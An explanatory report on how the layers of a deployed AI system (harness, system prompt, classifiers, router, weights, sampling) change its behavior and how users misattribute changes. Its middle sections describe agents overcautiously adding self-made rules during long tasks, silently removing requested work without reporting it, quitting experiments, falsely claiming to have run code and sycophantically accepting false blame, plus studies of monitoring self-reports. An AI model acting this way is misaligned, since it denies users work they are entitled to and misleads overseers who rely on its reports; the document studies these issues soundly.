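# Telling users which layer of an AI system changed its behavior

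## The parts of an AI system that shape its answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model surrounded by a lot of other software. The model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to work out what text is likely to follow the text so far. The surrounding software determines what text goes in, which of several models receives it, and whether the reply reaches the user's screen. Companies revise all of this often, sometimes one part at a time. The revisions look alike to users, who see only that a question that got one kind of answer last week gets another kind today.

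In this report, a layer is any part of a deployed AI system that affects its answers and that someone can change separately. These layers are different from the layers of a neural network. Attribution means establishing which layer caused a change in behavior, which helps users decide how to respond. Someone whose chemistry question triggered a filter can reword the question, but rewording will do little for someone who dislikes the manner of a newly trained model.

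It is difficult to tell users which layer changed a system's behavior, partly because different people manage different layers. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* gives the example of a customer-service chatbot. One organization provides the model, another hosts it, a client company adds guardrails and its own documents, and the customer adds personal settings. Each can typically see and control only the parts it manages.

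### From the screen to the answer

Suppose a pharmacology student opens the Claude app, selects Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, and asks how tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, stops nerves from firing.

When the student presses "send", her question goes to the harness, the software that manages the model's context (all the text it receives), tools, memory and settings. The harness adds earlier turns of the conversation, attached files, search results and notes saved from old chats, so the model receives much more text than she typed. If one of those notes records that she has an exam on Friday, the answer may be shorter and more like a revision card. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 announced that memory now works across ordinary chats and Cowork, another of its products, and is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans. A change like that can alter answers without any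 change to the model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, holds that the surrounding code and prompts can matter as much as the model in agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out longer tasks.

The harness places the system prompt ahead of the conversation. The company or an app developer writes this text to instruct the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in its apps supplies the current date and encourages certain habits, such as formatting code in a standard way, and the company updates it periodically. The model reads the prompt as text, just as it reads the student's own words, and the prompt shifts the odds of what comes next, sometimes substantially, without changing any weights. In tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on the preceding version, 5.1, the safety instructions in the app's prompt improved the model's handling of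 harmful requests, in single messages and in longer exchanges. Some of the caution users see in the app therefore comes from the system prompt. A developer who reaches the same model through the API (the interface through which other software uses it) does not get that prompt and has to write one.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. But the published text is only the core. When Willison later asked Claude about a rule he could not find on the public page, Claude described further blocks of text, on topics such as memory, web search and file creation, that the harness adds depending on the features in use. A model's description of its own context is weaker evidence than a company document, but this one fits how a harness works.

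The next part is the input classifier. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that labels a request or an answer. It typically produces a score, which the system compares with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a request that scores 0.83 is flagged, and one that scores 0.78 goes on to the model unchanged. The classifier never alters the model itself. Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous requests but also produce more false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier flags.

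Anthropic runs such checks on every request to Fable 5 and 5.1, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. They screen for offensive hacking techniques, a large share of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, attempts to copy the model by harvesting its output, and a narrow set of AI-development tasks. The biology category includes toxicology, so the student's question could trigger a check. The checks cover everything the model reads, so a PDF or a search result can trigger one even when the typed question would not. Anthropic made the checks broad on purpose. A very broad biology filter allowed the company to release Fable 5 while it worked on a narrower one. Waiting would have delayed general access by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*.

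The router, the part that picks which model answers, determines what happens to a flagged request. It may refuse the request or use a fallback, sending it to another model, usually a weaker one. In most Claude applications, Fable 5.2's flagged cybersecurity requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and its flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. So if the pufferfish question scores too high, Opus 5 will answer it. On the preceding Fable versions, the app shows a notice and labels the reply with the model's name, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If a student then asked about homework deadlines, Opus would answer that question too.

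If nothing flags the question, it reaches Fable's weights. The computer breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through the weights, and obtains a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training set those weights. In the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and each error leads to small corrections to the weights. In CSET's example, a model that confidently predicts "the" after "to be or not to" gets a correction that makes "be" more likely next time. Post-training, the further training that follows, shapes manner, values and refusals. For instance, people might mark a hateful reply as bad, and training then adjusts the weights to make such replies rarer. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so nothing the student types changes them.

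Because the same weights produce every answer, a change in post-training can affect answers it wasn't meant to affect. According to CSET, two post-training processes compounded each other in April 2026 and caused OpenAI's GPT models to mention goblins unusually often.

A company can also intervene inside the model while it runs. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the company can switch on for some requests. Engineers train it by parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which leaves the original weights unchanged. Where the model would multiply its internal numbers *x* by a weight matrix *W*, a common kind of adapter adds a correction built from two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the result is *Wx* + *BAx*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of width eight holds 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. A simpler intervention is to add a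 steering vector, *v*, which is a direction that researchers have associated with some trait. At some point in the calculation, the system replaces the model's internal activity, a list of numbers *h*, with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength and a value of zero removes the effect. One way to find *v* is to average the model's activity over many texts that show the trait and subtract the average over many texts that lack it.

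The remaining parts are the effort and sampling settings. Effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 5, for example, has five effort levels, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. Sampling settings control how the computer picks each token from the model's probabilities. The best known is temperature, *T*. Each candidate token has a raw score *z*, and its probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is chosen 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent at 0.5. Lower temperatures make the text steadier and duller. At any temperature above zero, the same question can get different answers even when every layer is unchanged, so a single odd reply is poor evidence that the company has altered anything.

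Last, an output classifier checks the answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains what happens next if fallback is switched on in the API. If the developer is streaming the answer, a second model continues from the partial text, so the finished answer contains text from both models. If the answer arrives all at once, the system discards the first model's text and the second model starts over.

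### How the layers compare

The times below are rough estimates, for a company that has kept its earlier versions.

| Layer | Time to change and to reverse | Requests it affects | Who controls it | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Hours to days, both ways | All that use the feature in question | Developer of the product; user, for memory and tools | Release notes, if the company writes them |
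| System prompt | Minutes to hours, both ways | Every request in that product | Model developer in its own app; app developer elsewhere | A dated text, if the company publishes it |
| Input classifier | Minutes for a threshold, days to weeks for new rules or retraining; quick to reverse | Runs on all, changes only those it flags | Model developer | Notice in the app; refusal code in the API |
| Router | Minutes to hours, both ways | Flagged requests, and often later turns of the same conversation | Model developer; app developer and user in part | Name of the model that answered |
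| Weights | Weeks to months to train; about a day to start restoring an old version | Every request | Model developer | A new version name, if the company gives one |
| Adapter or steering vector | Hours to weeks to make; seconds to switch on or off | All, or a chosen few | Whoever runs the model | None, unless the company adds one |
| Effort and sampling settings | Immediate, both ways | Every request under that setting | User or app developer; model developer sets the defaults | The setting itself |
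| Output classifier | As for the input classifier | Only the answers it flags | Model developer | A reply that stops midway; refusal code in the API |

A system prompt can be changed faster than a model's weights. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery and began a full return to the earlier model on Monday, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). For about a day, users were talking to the faulty weights under a corrective prompt. Restoring old weights is far quicker than training new ones, which is why the two times in the table's row for weights differ so much. Classifiers fall between prompts and weights in speed. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind its biology classifier for Fable 5. After a report from Amazon described a way around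 the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

Classifiers leave the most detailed traces, at least for developers. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the API returns a stop reason of "refusal" with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and if another model took over, the response includes that model's name. Inspect, a testing tool described in *Fallbacks* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), records which model gave each answer. But the category field is empty when a refusal fits no named category. After a fallback, the API may also send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Those turns lack the usual handover marker, so a developer has to check the model's name. The API also counts a refusal as a successful response, so a company that monitors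 only its error rate will miss a surge in refusals.

A refusal that comes from the weights has no code. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes the classifier's stop from the model's own refusal, which arrives as ordinary text, and from the error the API returns when a request fails validation. To the student, "I can't help with that" looks much the same whichever part produced it.

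### One model in two configurations

Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November 9 announcement, describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) states in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos's more permissive safeguards are the only difference. Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 pair also describes two configurations with identical weights, but it describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another.

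If the student could ask both Mythos and Fable her pufferfish question, she would get equivalent answers, apart from random variation in sampling, as long as Fable's classifiers didn't flag it. If they did, Opus 5 would answer in place of Fable, and she might reasonably but wrongly conclude that Mythos knows more pharmacology than Fable.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 get similar benchmark scores when Fable's safeguards rarely intervene. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6 percent for Fable with its safeguards on and 75.3 percent for Mythos. A few flagged tasks or chance could explain the gap. For cybersecurity and protein design, the same table gives scores only for Mythos, such as 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench. Those scores reflect the weights both models share, but they are a poor guide to what a Fable subscriber will get, because the safeguards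 are designed to block or limit that kind of work.

Anthropic could move a customer from one configuration to the other without training anything. The move would be a serving-time change, which the system applies while the model is answering, such as a change to prompts, classifiers, routing or effort settings. A training-time change, such as new post-training, alters the weights beforehand.

### Where prompt, classifier and weights are not enough

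Changes to an AI system often fit into one of three categories, in which somebody edited the prompt, adjusted a filter, or retrained the model. Adapters and steering vectors don't fit neatly into any of them. An adapter is trained like weights but switched on like a filter, and a steering vector acts inside the model without new text or new weights. A company that used a steering vector to make every answer blander could truthfully announce that it had not retrained anything or touched the prompt. Quantization, which Neumann and Singh list among the mechanisms between a model and its users, is also hard to classify. It stores each weight with less precision to save memory and computing time. This changes the weights slightly without any training, and most companies would still call the result the same model.

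One layer can also trigger another. When a classifier flags a conversation, the harness may not block it but instead add a paragraph to the prompt telling the model to be brief or leave out details. The classifier then causes the change through the prompt, but people who read the published prompt won't see that paragraph, because it is added only in flagged conversations. Interventions on selected requests can be completely hidden from users, as Fortune (2026) reports one on Fable 5 was in June 2026. Anthropic later agreed to make it visible, as Mowshowitz records in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic openly uses a milder link between routing and the prompt. In a prompt passage about conversations that its safeguards have sent to Opus 5, it warns the model that the user may be confused and provides a quotation from the company's blog to help the model explain. The quotation includes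 the estimate that the safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

Faults and capacity shortages can also change an answer, and they belong under none of the three headings. In Anthropic's API, only a classifier's decision triggers a fallback to another model. If the requested model is overloaded or its server fails, the developer gets an error, which is easy to recognize. A shortage is harder to recognize when a classifier flags a request and the fallback model has reached its usage limit. The API then skips the second attempt and returns the refusal, which looks to the user like a stricter policy, even though the same question would have got an answer at a quieter time. Faults in the harness can be even harder to spot, as those in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were, because a model that receives the wrong context or settings still produces fluent text.

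Companies add to the confusion by changing several parts at once. Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026 with new weights and a revised system prompt, so a user who noticed a new tone that week had two possible causes to consider. Neumann and Singh borrow a metaphor from earlier research, comparing an AI system to a soup whose ingredients often blend, so that when it tastes off there may be no single ingredient to blame. The comparison suits prompts and weights, which both affect every word, but it suits the router much less, because the name of the model that answered is enough to tell whether routing was responsible.

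### What a user can do about each layer

If a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic advises Fable users to edit the flagged message before they retry, because it stays in the conversation and can trigger the same check again. If the typed question is harmless, a file or a search result may have triggered the check. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they can choose between editing it and using a weaker model. The closest thing to an appeal is the "Send feedback" button, since Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow the filters. Professionals in security and the life sciences can apply to its verification programs for looser safeguards. Repeated attempts can cost money in the API, where Anthropic charges for biology refusals even when they arrive before any output. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals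 that arrive that early, on the grounds that false positives are rarer in biology.

Some blocks are caused by wording that the developer wrote and forgot. One of Anthropic's classifiers reacts to requests that the model copy its private reasoning into its answer, and such a request may be in a system prompt or a tool description. In that case, the recommended fix is for the developer to change the prompt, not to send the request to another model.

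A refusal from the model itself doesn't depend on a threshold, so more context or a plainer statement of purpose may be enough to resolve it, and switching off the fallback will do nothing. If the problem is in the system prompt of someone else's app, the app's developer is the one to complain to, because the model's maker may never have seen the prompt. Problems with memory are easier to fix because Claude's users can read, edit and delete what it has stored. Thin or hasty answers may only need a higher effort setting. If the server is overloaded, users have to wait.

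Users have the fewest options when it comes to the weights. In a chat app, they can choose among the models on the menu or switch to another company's product. Developers can do more because they request a model by name ("claude-fable-5-2", for example) and can keep requesting that version after a newer one appears, for as long as the company offers it. They can also name fallback models they have tested. Pinning a version keeps the weights fixed, but the other layers can still change. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian edition of Anthropic's system prompt page, dates the Opus 5 prompt November 9, more than two months after the company used Opus 5 as a comparison in its September system card. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier for Fable 5 in its own apps and on its own platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Until those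 clouds updated, two developers who had pinned the same model could send it the same biology question and only one might get an answer.

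## Why users blame the wrong layer

On November 24, 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that if people use Claude models for research, "they'll try to sabotage the work at every stage". He meant machine-learning research. Schirano runs the startup MagicPath and once worked for Anthropic on contract. His post passed 18,000 likes and 2.5 million views, according to Faisal's *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (2026), and within days other developers had posted similar complaints.

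Schirano gave a description but no data. He had built DoNotSabotage, a "skill" (a set of reusable instructions for an AI agent) that hands research work from Claude to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon. Pearl reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (2026) that, according to Schirano, Claude conceded "a mistake" when he confronted it but gave no explanation.

Cornelißen's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) reports that a developer who posts as Astropulse said he had been skeptical of the claim and had tested it on his own project. He compared a model that Claude had supervised for 24,000 training steps (rounds of correction to the weights) with one that Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. He also had Gemini audit his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down his tools. If both agents had the same data and goal, the comparison suggests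 that Claude's run went badly, but it can't show why. Two agents will make different choices about data and settings, and one poor early choice can spoil a long run whether or not the harm was deliberate.

Jake Kozloski, founder of the dating company Keeper AI, complained that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" in a model of attraction and had deliberately sabotaged a second model, which estimates IQ. Some readers were more troubled by the product than by the alleged sabotage. But Kozloski posted a timestamped account of what happened. If it is accurate, the agent agreed to add a policy on race, later removed it because of a rule it had made for itself, and never reported the removal.

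Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied to Schirano in a post on November 25, "We don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time," and added that the company had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. Two days later he wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" and that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks".

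### Three explanations for one complaint

Those replies refer to three different causes, and a user could mistake any of them for sabotage.

To degrade answers at serving time, the system would have to recognize a research request and then interfere, for example by adding a paragraph to the prompt or applying a steering vector. Anthropic did this to some requests for two days in June 2026 and says it has since stopped. Nobody in the November dispute produced evidence that the practice had returned, though people outside the company have not been able to rule it out.

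Anthropic announced the training limit when it launched Fable 5.2. According to the launch post, quoted in Breunig's *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026), the model performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in areas that include kernel optimization (tuning the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips) and improving the architecture of language models. Breunig also reports that Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, on benchmarks of AI development. People disappointed by Fable 5.2 at this work may well have run into the limit. But a limit on skill should produce the failures of a less skilled model, and it doesn't readily explain why an agent would write a rule, delete it and not mention it.

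Overcaution, a tendency in the weights that depends on what has built up in the context, explains that behavior better. During a long job the model sets itself rules, perhaps sensible ones at first, and keeps following them after they start to conflict with what the user wants. According to Cornelißen's account of the second statement, Anthropic says the same thing happens with Opus 5.5, which did not receive the training changes. Kozloski's case fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that post-training made Claude reluctant to sort people by race and the reluctance showed up in the code. Anthropic applied its diagnosis only to "some reports", and Arbus did not say in the posts how many sessions the company had examined.

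The three explanations lead to different predictions. A serving-time change can start or stop overnight under the same model name. The training limit has been in Fable 5.2 since its release on November 9 and can't explain trouble with Opus 5.5. Overcaution should get worse as tasks get longer and should also appear in work unrelated to AI. A user who recorded the model's name, the date and the length of the task could use these differences to narrow down the cause somewhat. Schirano's post didn't name a specific model and referred only to "Claude models".

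*Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports, citing the system card, that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63 percent of research tests. Fable 5.2 has the same weights, so its users may see the same behavior, and a developer who returns to an unfinished run could easily suspect sabotage.

Deliberate, hidden sabotage remains unproven. Breunig had seen only screenshots and hearsay, not full traces (complete records of what an agent did) or repeatable experiments. Some developers on the forum Hacker News replied that Claude and OpenAI's Codex make equally clumsy choices when the work is not well documented. Much of the argument conflated two claims that need separate evidence. The first, which Anthropic itself states, is that it deliberately limited Fable 5.2 in some kinds of AI research. This does little to establish the second claim, that Claude secretly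 damages its customers' projects.

### Where the confusion comes from

People call the whole system "Claude", so a complaint about any part of it becomes a complaint about Claude. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, called the behavior "terrible" in the November thread and said it had interrupted his research in set theory. He later clarified that he was criticizing Anthropic's anti-distillation feature, which is meant to stop people from copying a model by harvesting its output. That safeguard had nothing to do with Fable 5.2's research skills, but his complaint appeared to support Schirano's. Another safeguard, which does concern AI research, can end an API request with a refusal in the category "frontier_llm". This refusal is visible, unlike the alleged sabotage, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it.

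The harness can also change a model's apparent character. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone blames an agent for a fault in work that is actually correct. Grok 4.5 damaged the correct work in 27 percent of runs inside Claude Code and 43 percent inside OpenCode, another programming tool. A developer who switched from Claude Code to OpenCode between projects could reasonably conclude that the model had got worse.

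Chance produces apparent changes too. Suppose a model completes a task 80 percent of the time and nobody changes anything. If 10,000 people try it once on Monday and once on Tuesday, about 1,600 of them will see it succeed and then fail. Another 1,600 will see the reverse, but they have little reason to post about it. Long tasks make this worse. An agent that makes one bad choice in every 200 decisions has a 53 percent chance of making at least one in a task of 150 decisions, if the errors are independent. Most users can't afford to repeat a long training run ten times to find out whether they were unlucky.

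Several real changes often happen at once. The November 9 release brought new weights, limits on what those weights had learned, and fallbacks to Opus 5 for a few AI-development topics. The user's own work also changes, which is easy to forget. Breunig had been doing web development, where short prompts are usually enough, before he began experiments on decision models that were unlike most of a language model's training data. He then found Claude frustrating. If he mentioned a question to look into later, it would silently change several variables in the next run, and he would have to find the changes and start again. Written instructions to freeze the variables and try one thing at a time mostly solved the problem. He has had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and he reports that it occurs even in models with their guardrails removed. This is evidence against an Anthropic-specific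 rule being the cause, at least for this symptom.

Breunig's explanation is that AI companies now train models to be proactive. Users dislike constant questions, so the models make assumptions and carry on, doing more work than anyone can review. Users hardly notice the assumptions they agree with, but those they disagree with look like incompetence or worse. This explanation seems right for experiments with many settings, where one unreported edit can invalidate a result. It is less convincing for Kozloski's case, in which the agent allegedly reversed something it had been told to do.

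The companies' wording adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic's launch post exempts "traditional AI or machine learning research" from the training limit but says the limit covers work on language-model architectures, and many projects are both. Cornelißen points out that the limit may therefore affect work that users regard as ordinary. The post also promises "We do not alter these capabilities" while the model is serving users. In context, "these capabilities" are the ones the training limit spared, so the promise, read strictly, doesn't cover kernel work. Arbus's sentence about AI research is broader. Yet the system openly passes questions about kernel work on certain unusual chips to Opus 5, and a customer might fairly say that this gives them a worse answer at serving time. Anthropic presumably means that it doesn't do this secretly.

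In November people were again sharing screenshots of the system card for the original Fable 5, which described safeguards that users would not see. Users can't tell a hidden limit from an ordinary bad run, so they can believe a denial only if they trust the company, and many AI developers had stopped trusting Anthropic's word in June. Social media users have the same doubt about shadowbanning, the quiet reduction of a post's reach. Anthropic did describe the June safeguards in a published document, which counts modestly in its favor, even though it hid them in the conversation itself.

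### Why asking the chatbot doesn't settle it

Schirano asked Claude, as many people do. Asking can help when the cause is in the context, including the system prompt, because the model can often quote or summarize that text. Breunig credits the developer Jesse Vincent with the habit of asking a model why it did something odd, which tends to turn up a stray remark from hundreds of lines earlier. Arbus's advice to have Claude review and remove the rules it made for itself works on the same principle. That advice may fail if the harness has since shortened the conversation to save space and dropped the rule.

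A model can't inspect its weights to find out what post-training rewarded. It also can't look inside a classifier, and after a fallback the second model has information about the switch only if someone put it in the prompt. A chatbot asked about these things will still answer, because it was trained to produce plausible text. Some of that text comes from what other people have written about it. In the Fable and Mythos 5.2 system card, which Breunig quotes, Anthropic reports that Mythos answered some interview questions about its own welfare by repeating online material almost word for word. If a user asks Claude whether it sabotages AI research, some of the answer may come from news coverage of the June safeguards.

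*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) measured how well a model reports its own conduct. The researchers tested an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, in situations where its training might favor a misleading answer. In some, the model changed an ethical judgment to please the user. In others, it cheated on a programming task or claimed to have run code it hadn't run. The researchers then asked the model itself and other systems about this behavior.

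Each method was scored by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher misbehavior score to a conversation in which the misbehavior happened than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Directly questioning the model that wrote the transcript averaged 0.776, while a different, more capable model that only read the transcript averaged 0.828. In one example, the model falsely claimed to have executed code and stuck to the claim when the user asked about it.

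The same experiment included a separate "observer" role, which shared the model's weights but was rewarded only for accurate answers about the model's behavior. It scored 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data without access to those weights scored 0.684 and 0.647. The model's internal activity therefore seems to contain information about its behavior that its ordinary answers don't reveal. The paper cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found a comparable advantage when models explained their own computations, and another from 2025 by Comsa and Shanahan on how a model can describe its actions wrongly without any deceit. Commercial chatbots don't come with such an observer, and this one only answered questions about what the model had done, which is easier than working out whether a company changed the weights or the prompt.

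Accusations make self-reports less reliable. Breunig writes that a model "will almost always apologize" to an angry user, even when its work was good. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a paper on over-compliant coding agents, summarizes earlier experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In those experiments, assistants gave up correct answers when a user pushed back, and the human ratings used in training sometimes rewarded this behavior.

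Models vary widely in how often they accept false blame, so "almost always" is too strong. Mao and colleagues tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which the work was correct, the accusation was false, and the agent had no access to the facts that would settle the matter. The best response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the blame in 3.5 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 8.7 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41 percent, and Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, in 69 percent. In one task, someone blamed a valid security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted that deleting the setting would take the site off secure connections, but deleted it anyway.

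These rates can be used to estimate how likely it is that a confession reflects a real mistake. Suppose a model admits nine in ten of its real mistakes, and a user initially thinks a mistake is as likely as not. An admission then raises the probability of a real mistake to 91 percent at Opus 5's rate of false confession, 69 percent at GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 57 percent at the small Qwen model's. The benchmark scored whether agents accepted blame for a technical fault, which isn't quite the same as apologizing to someone who is upset, and it didn't include Fable 5.2. Still, if Fable behaves like the other Claude models, Schirano may have been right to take its admission as a sign that something had gone wrong. The admission wasn't evidence of sabotage, because the model doesn't have the knowledge of the training that a statement about motive would require.

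Asking a rival model to investigate has a related weakness. In Wu, Li and colleagues' *XYEval* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, an AI system added a confident but wrong suggestion to each task, such as "I think the issue is in" followed by the wrong file. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67 to 36 percent on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 90 to 75.5 percent on a set of software bugs. Gemini 3.7 Flash, however, did slightly better with the bad advice on one benchmark. *XYEval* didn't test code audits, but an agent told to look for sabotage has also received a confident suggestion, and it can find plenty to report in ordinary inefficient code. Astropulse's audit would have been more persuasive if Gemini had reviewed Claude's code alongside a human's without knowing which was which.

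### What users believe, and what they get right

The November posts are evidence of what an annoyed, technically skilled group believes, but not of how common those beliefs are among people who use a chatbot for recipes or homework. In the Reddit thread about Schirano's complaint, many people reported the same experience and saw an anticompetitive motive behind it. One user wrote that "something engineered into the models refuses to make things that can 'compete with it'." The guess is wrong in its details but not absurd, because Anthropic had engineered something into the model, for the stated purpose of slowing AI development. Breunig sees no reason why Anthropic couldn't have had both a safety motive and a commercial one.

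Users are often better at noticing a change than at explaining it. The people who found GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025 were right. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users asked for the old model back, and the company restored it for paying subscribers. Others complained that GPT-5 was stupid. Part of the trouble on launch day was in the router, which switches automatically between models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had been broken for some of the day and had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. The complaints described the answers accurately but were partly wrong to blame the model's weights. The 2026 faults in Claude Code were also outside the model.

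Agreement among users is weaker evidence than it looks, however. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* (2026) describes how Graham Barlow noticed in August 2026 that ChatGPT had begun to swear at him unprompted. His colleagues had noticed it too, and a search turned up two Reddit threads about it. So many reports within a few days are suggestive, but ChatGPT has so many users that a search for almost any quirk will find someone who has seen it, and asking colleagues about a quirk may change what they remember. Barlow had also written "God damn" earlier in his chat, which could have led the model to swear without any change by OpenAI.

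A report of the symptom is therefore usually more useful than a theory about the cause. Arbus asked people with suspicious sessions to send the session ID, which Claude Code displays when the user types "/status". Anthropic can use the ID to look up what happened in that session. Cornelißen considers this the only way to tell whether a given case was overcaution, the training limit or a real fault.

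## Finding the responsible layer from inside the company

How much Anthropic's engineers can learn from a session ID depends on what the company recorded during the session. A transcript can show that Claude gave a poor answer, but to find out why, engineers also need to know the version of each layer involved: the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers and their thresholds, the effort setting, the harness build, and the type of chip. If the log includes all of this, they can sort complaints by version before running any experiments. For example, if the bad sessions came from three different models but all used the same version of the system prompt, the prompt is the most likely cause.

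### Replay, swap and remove

Sorting can only suggest which layer is responsible, because versions tend to change together. To test each possibility, engineers resend saved requests, with all the text the harness added at the time, to both the old configuration and the new one. If the new one does worse, they swap one layer at a time, running the new prompt with everything else old, then the new weights with everything else old. It also helps to restore one old layer in the new configuration and see whether the fault goes away. If the prompt seems responsible, they delete its lines one at a time and rerun the tests after each deletion, a method called ablation. They test combinations of changes last because those take the most work.

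Replaying a coding agent's session is harder than replaying a chat question because the agent edited files and ran commands, so engineers must first restore the project to its original state. Once the agent runs a command that differs from the one in the original session, the saved log no longer shows what the agent would see next, so engineers have to run the rest of the session live.

Ablation can mislead, because removing a line can improve results even if that line wasn't the problem. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for coding agents, tested whether stray instructions in saved transcripts were hurting the agents that read them. Deleting the suspect lines raised the average number of successful runs out of four by 0.60, but deleting the same number of harmless lines at random raised it by 0.48. Most of the benefit apparently came from making the text shorter. An engineer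 who removes a line from a prompt and sees an improvement should therefore also try removing a harmless line of about the same length.

Another precaution is to compare the old configuration with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model. If two samples from one system differ by three points, a three-point gap between two systems means little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on five tasks, entirely because of one task. After three runs of each, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the gap on that task disappeared.

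To find the responsible layer, engineers inside the company can hold the weights fixed while they change the serving software, or the reverse. Outsiders can do little of this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which compared successive versions of hosted models as essay graders, could only measure the weights and the serving software together.

OpenAI followed much of this procedure in October 2025, after users complained that its programming agent Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the company moved all its staff to the setup customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn on a change for some users. A better feedback tool let engineers trace a complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer. They tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards, two months of prompt changes, and each type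 of hardware. They also compared the tokens reaching the model across several months of API versions and found two extra newline characters, which they judged harmless.

The company found several small causes and no big one. The prompt changes hadn't contributed. Some older hardware did slightly worse, so the company removed it. Accuracy fell when the harness repeatedly summarized a long conversation to save space, and this happened in more sessions over time. A bug in how the system restricted token choice made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

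The search may also have missed a separate fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer who posts as johnzfitch, traces it to version 0.43.0, released on October 1, 2025, in which a security step ran before the program's main code. The developer reported the fault in January 2026, and OpenAI then fixed it. OpenAI's tests had covered that version, so if this account is right, testing every version won't find a fault that the test tasks never trigger.

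### Three overlapping changes in Claude Code

Finding the responsible layer can take a long time, even when the causes are ordinary. Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March 2026. Anthropic's April report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the problems to three changes in the software around the model, while the weights and the API did not change.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default and many felt Claude had become less intelligent. The company reversed the change on April 7.

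The second change, on March 26, was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing its earlier computation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

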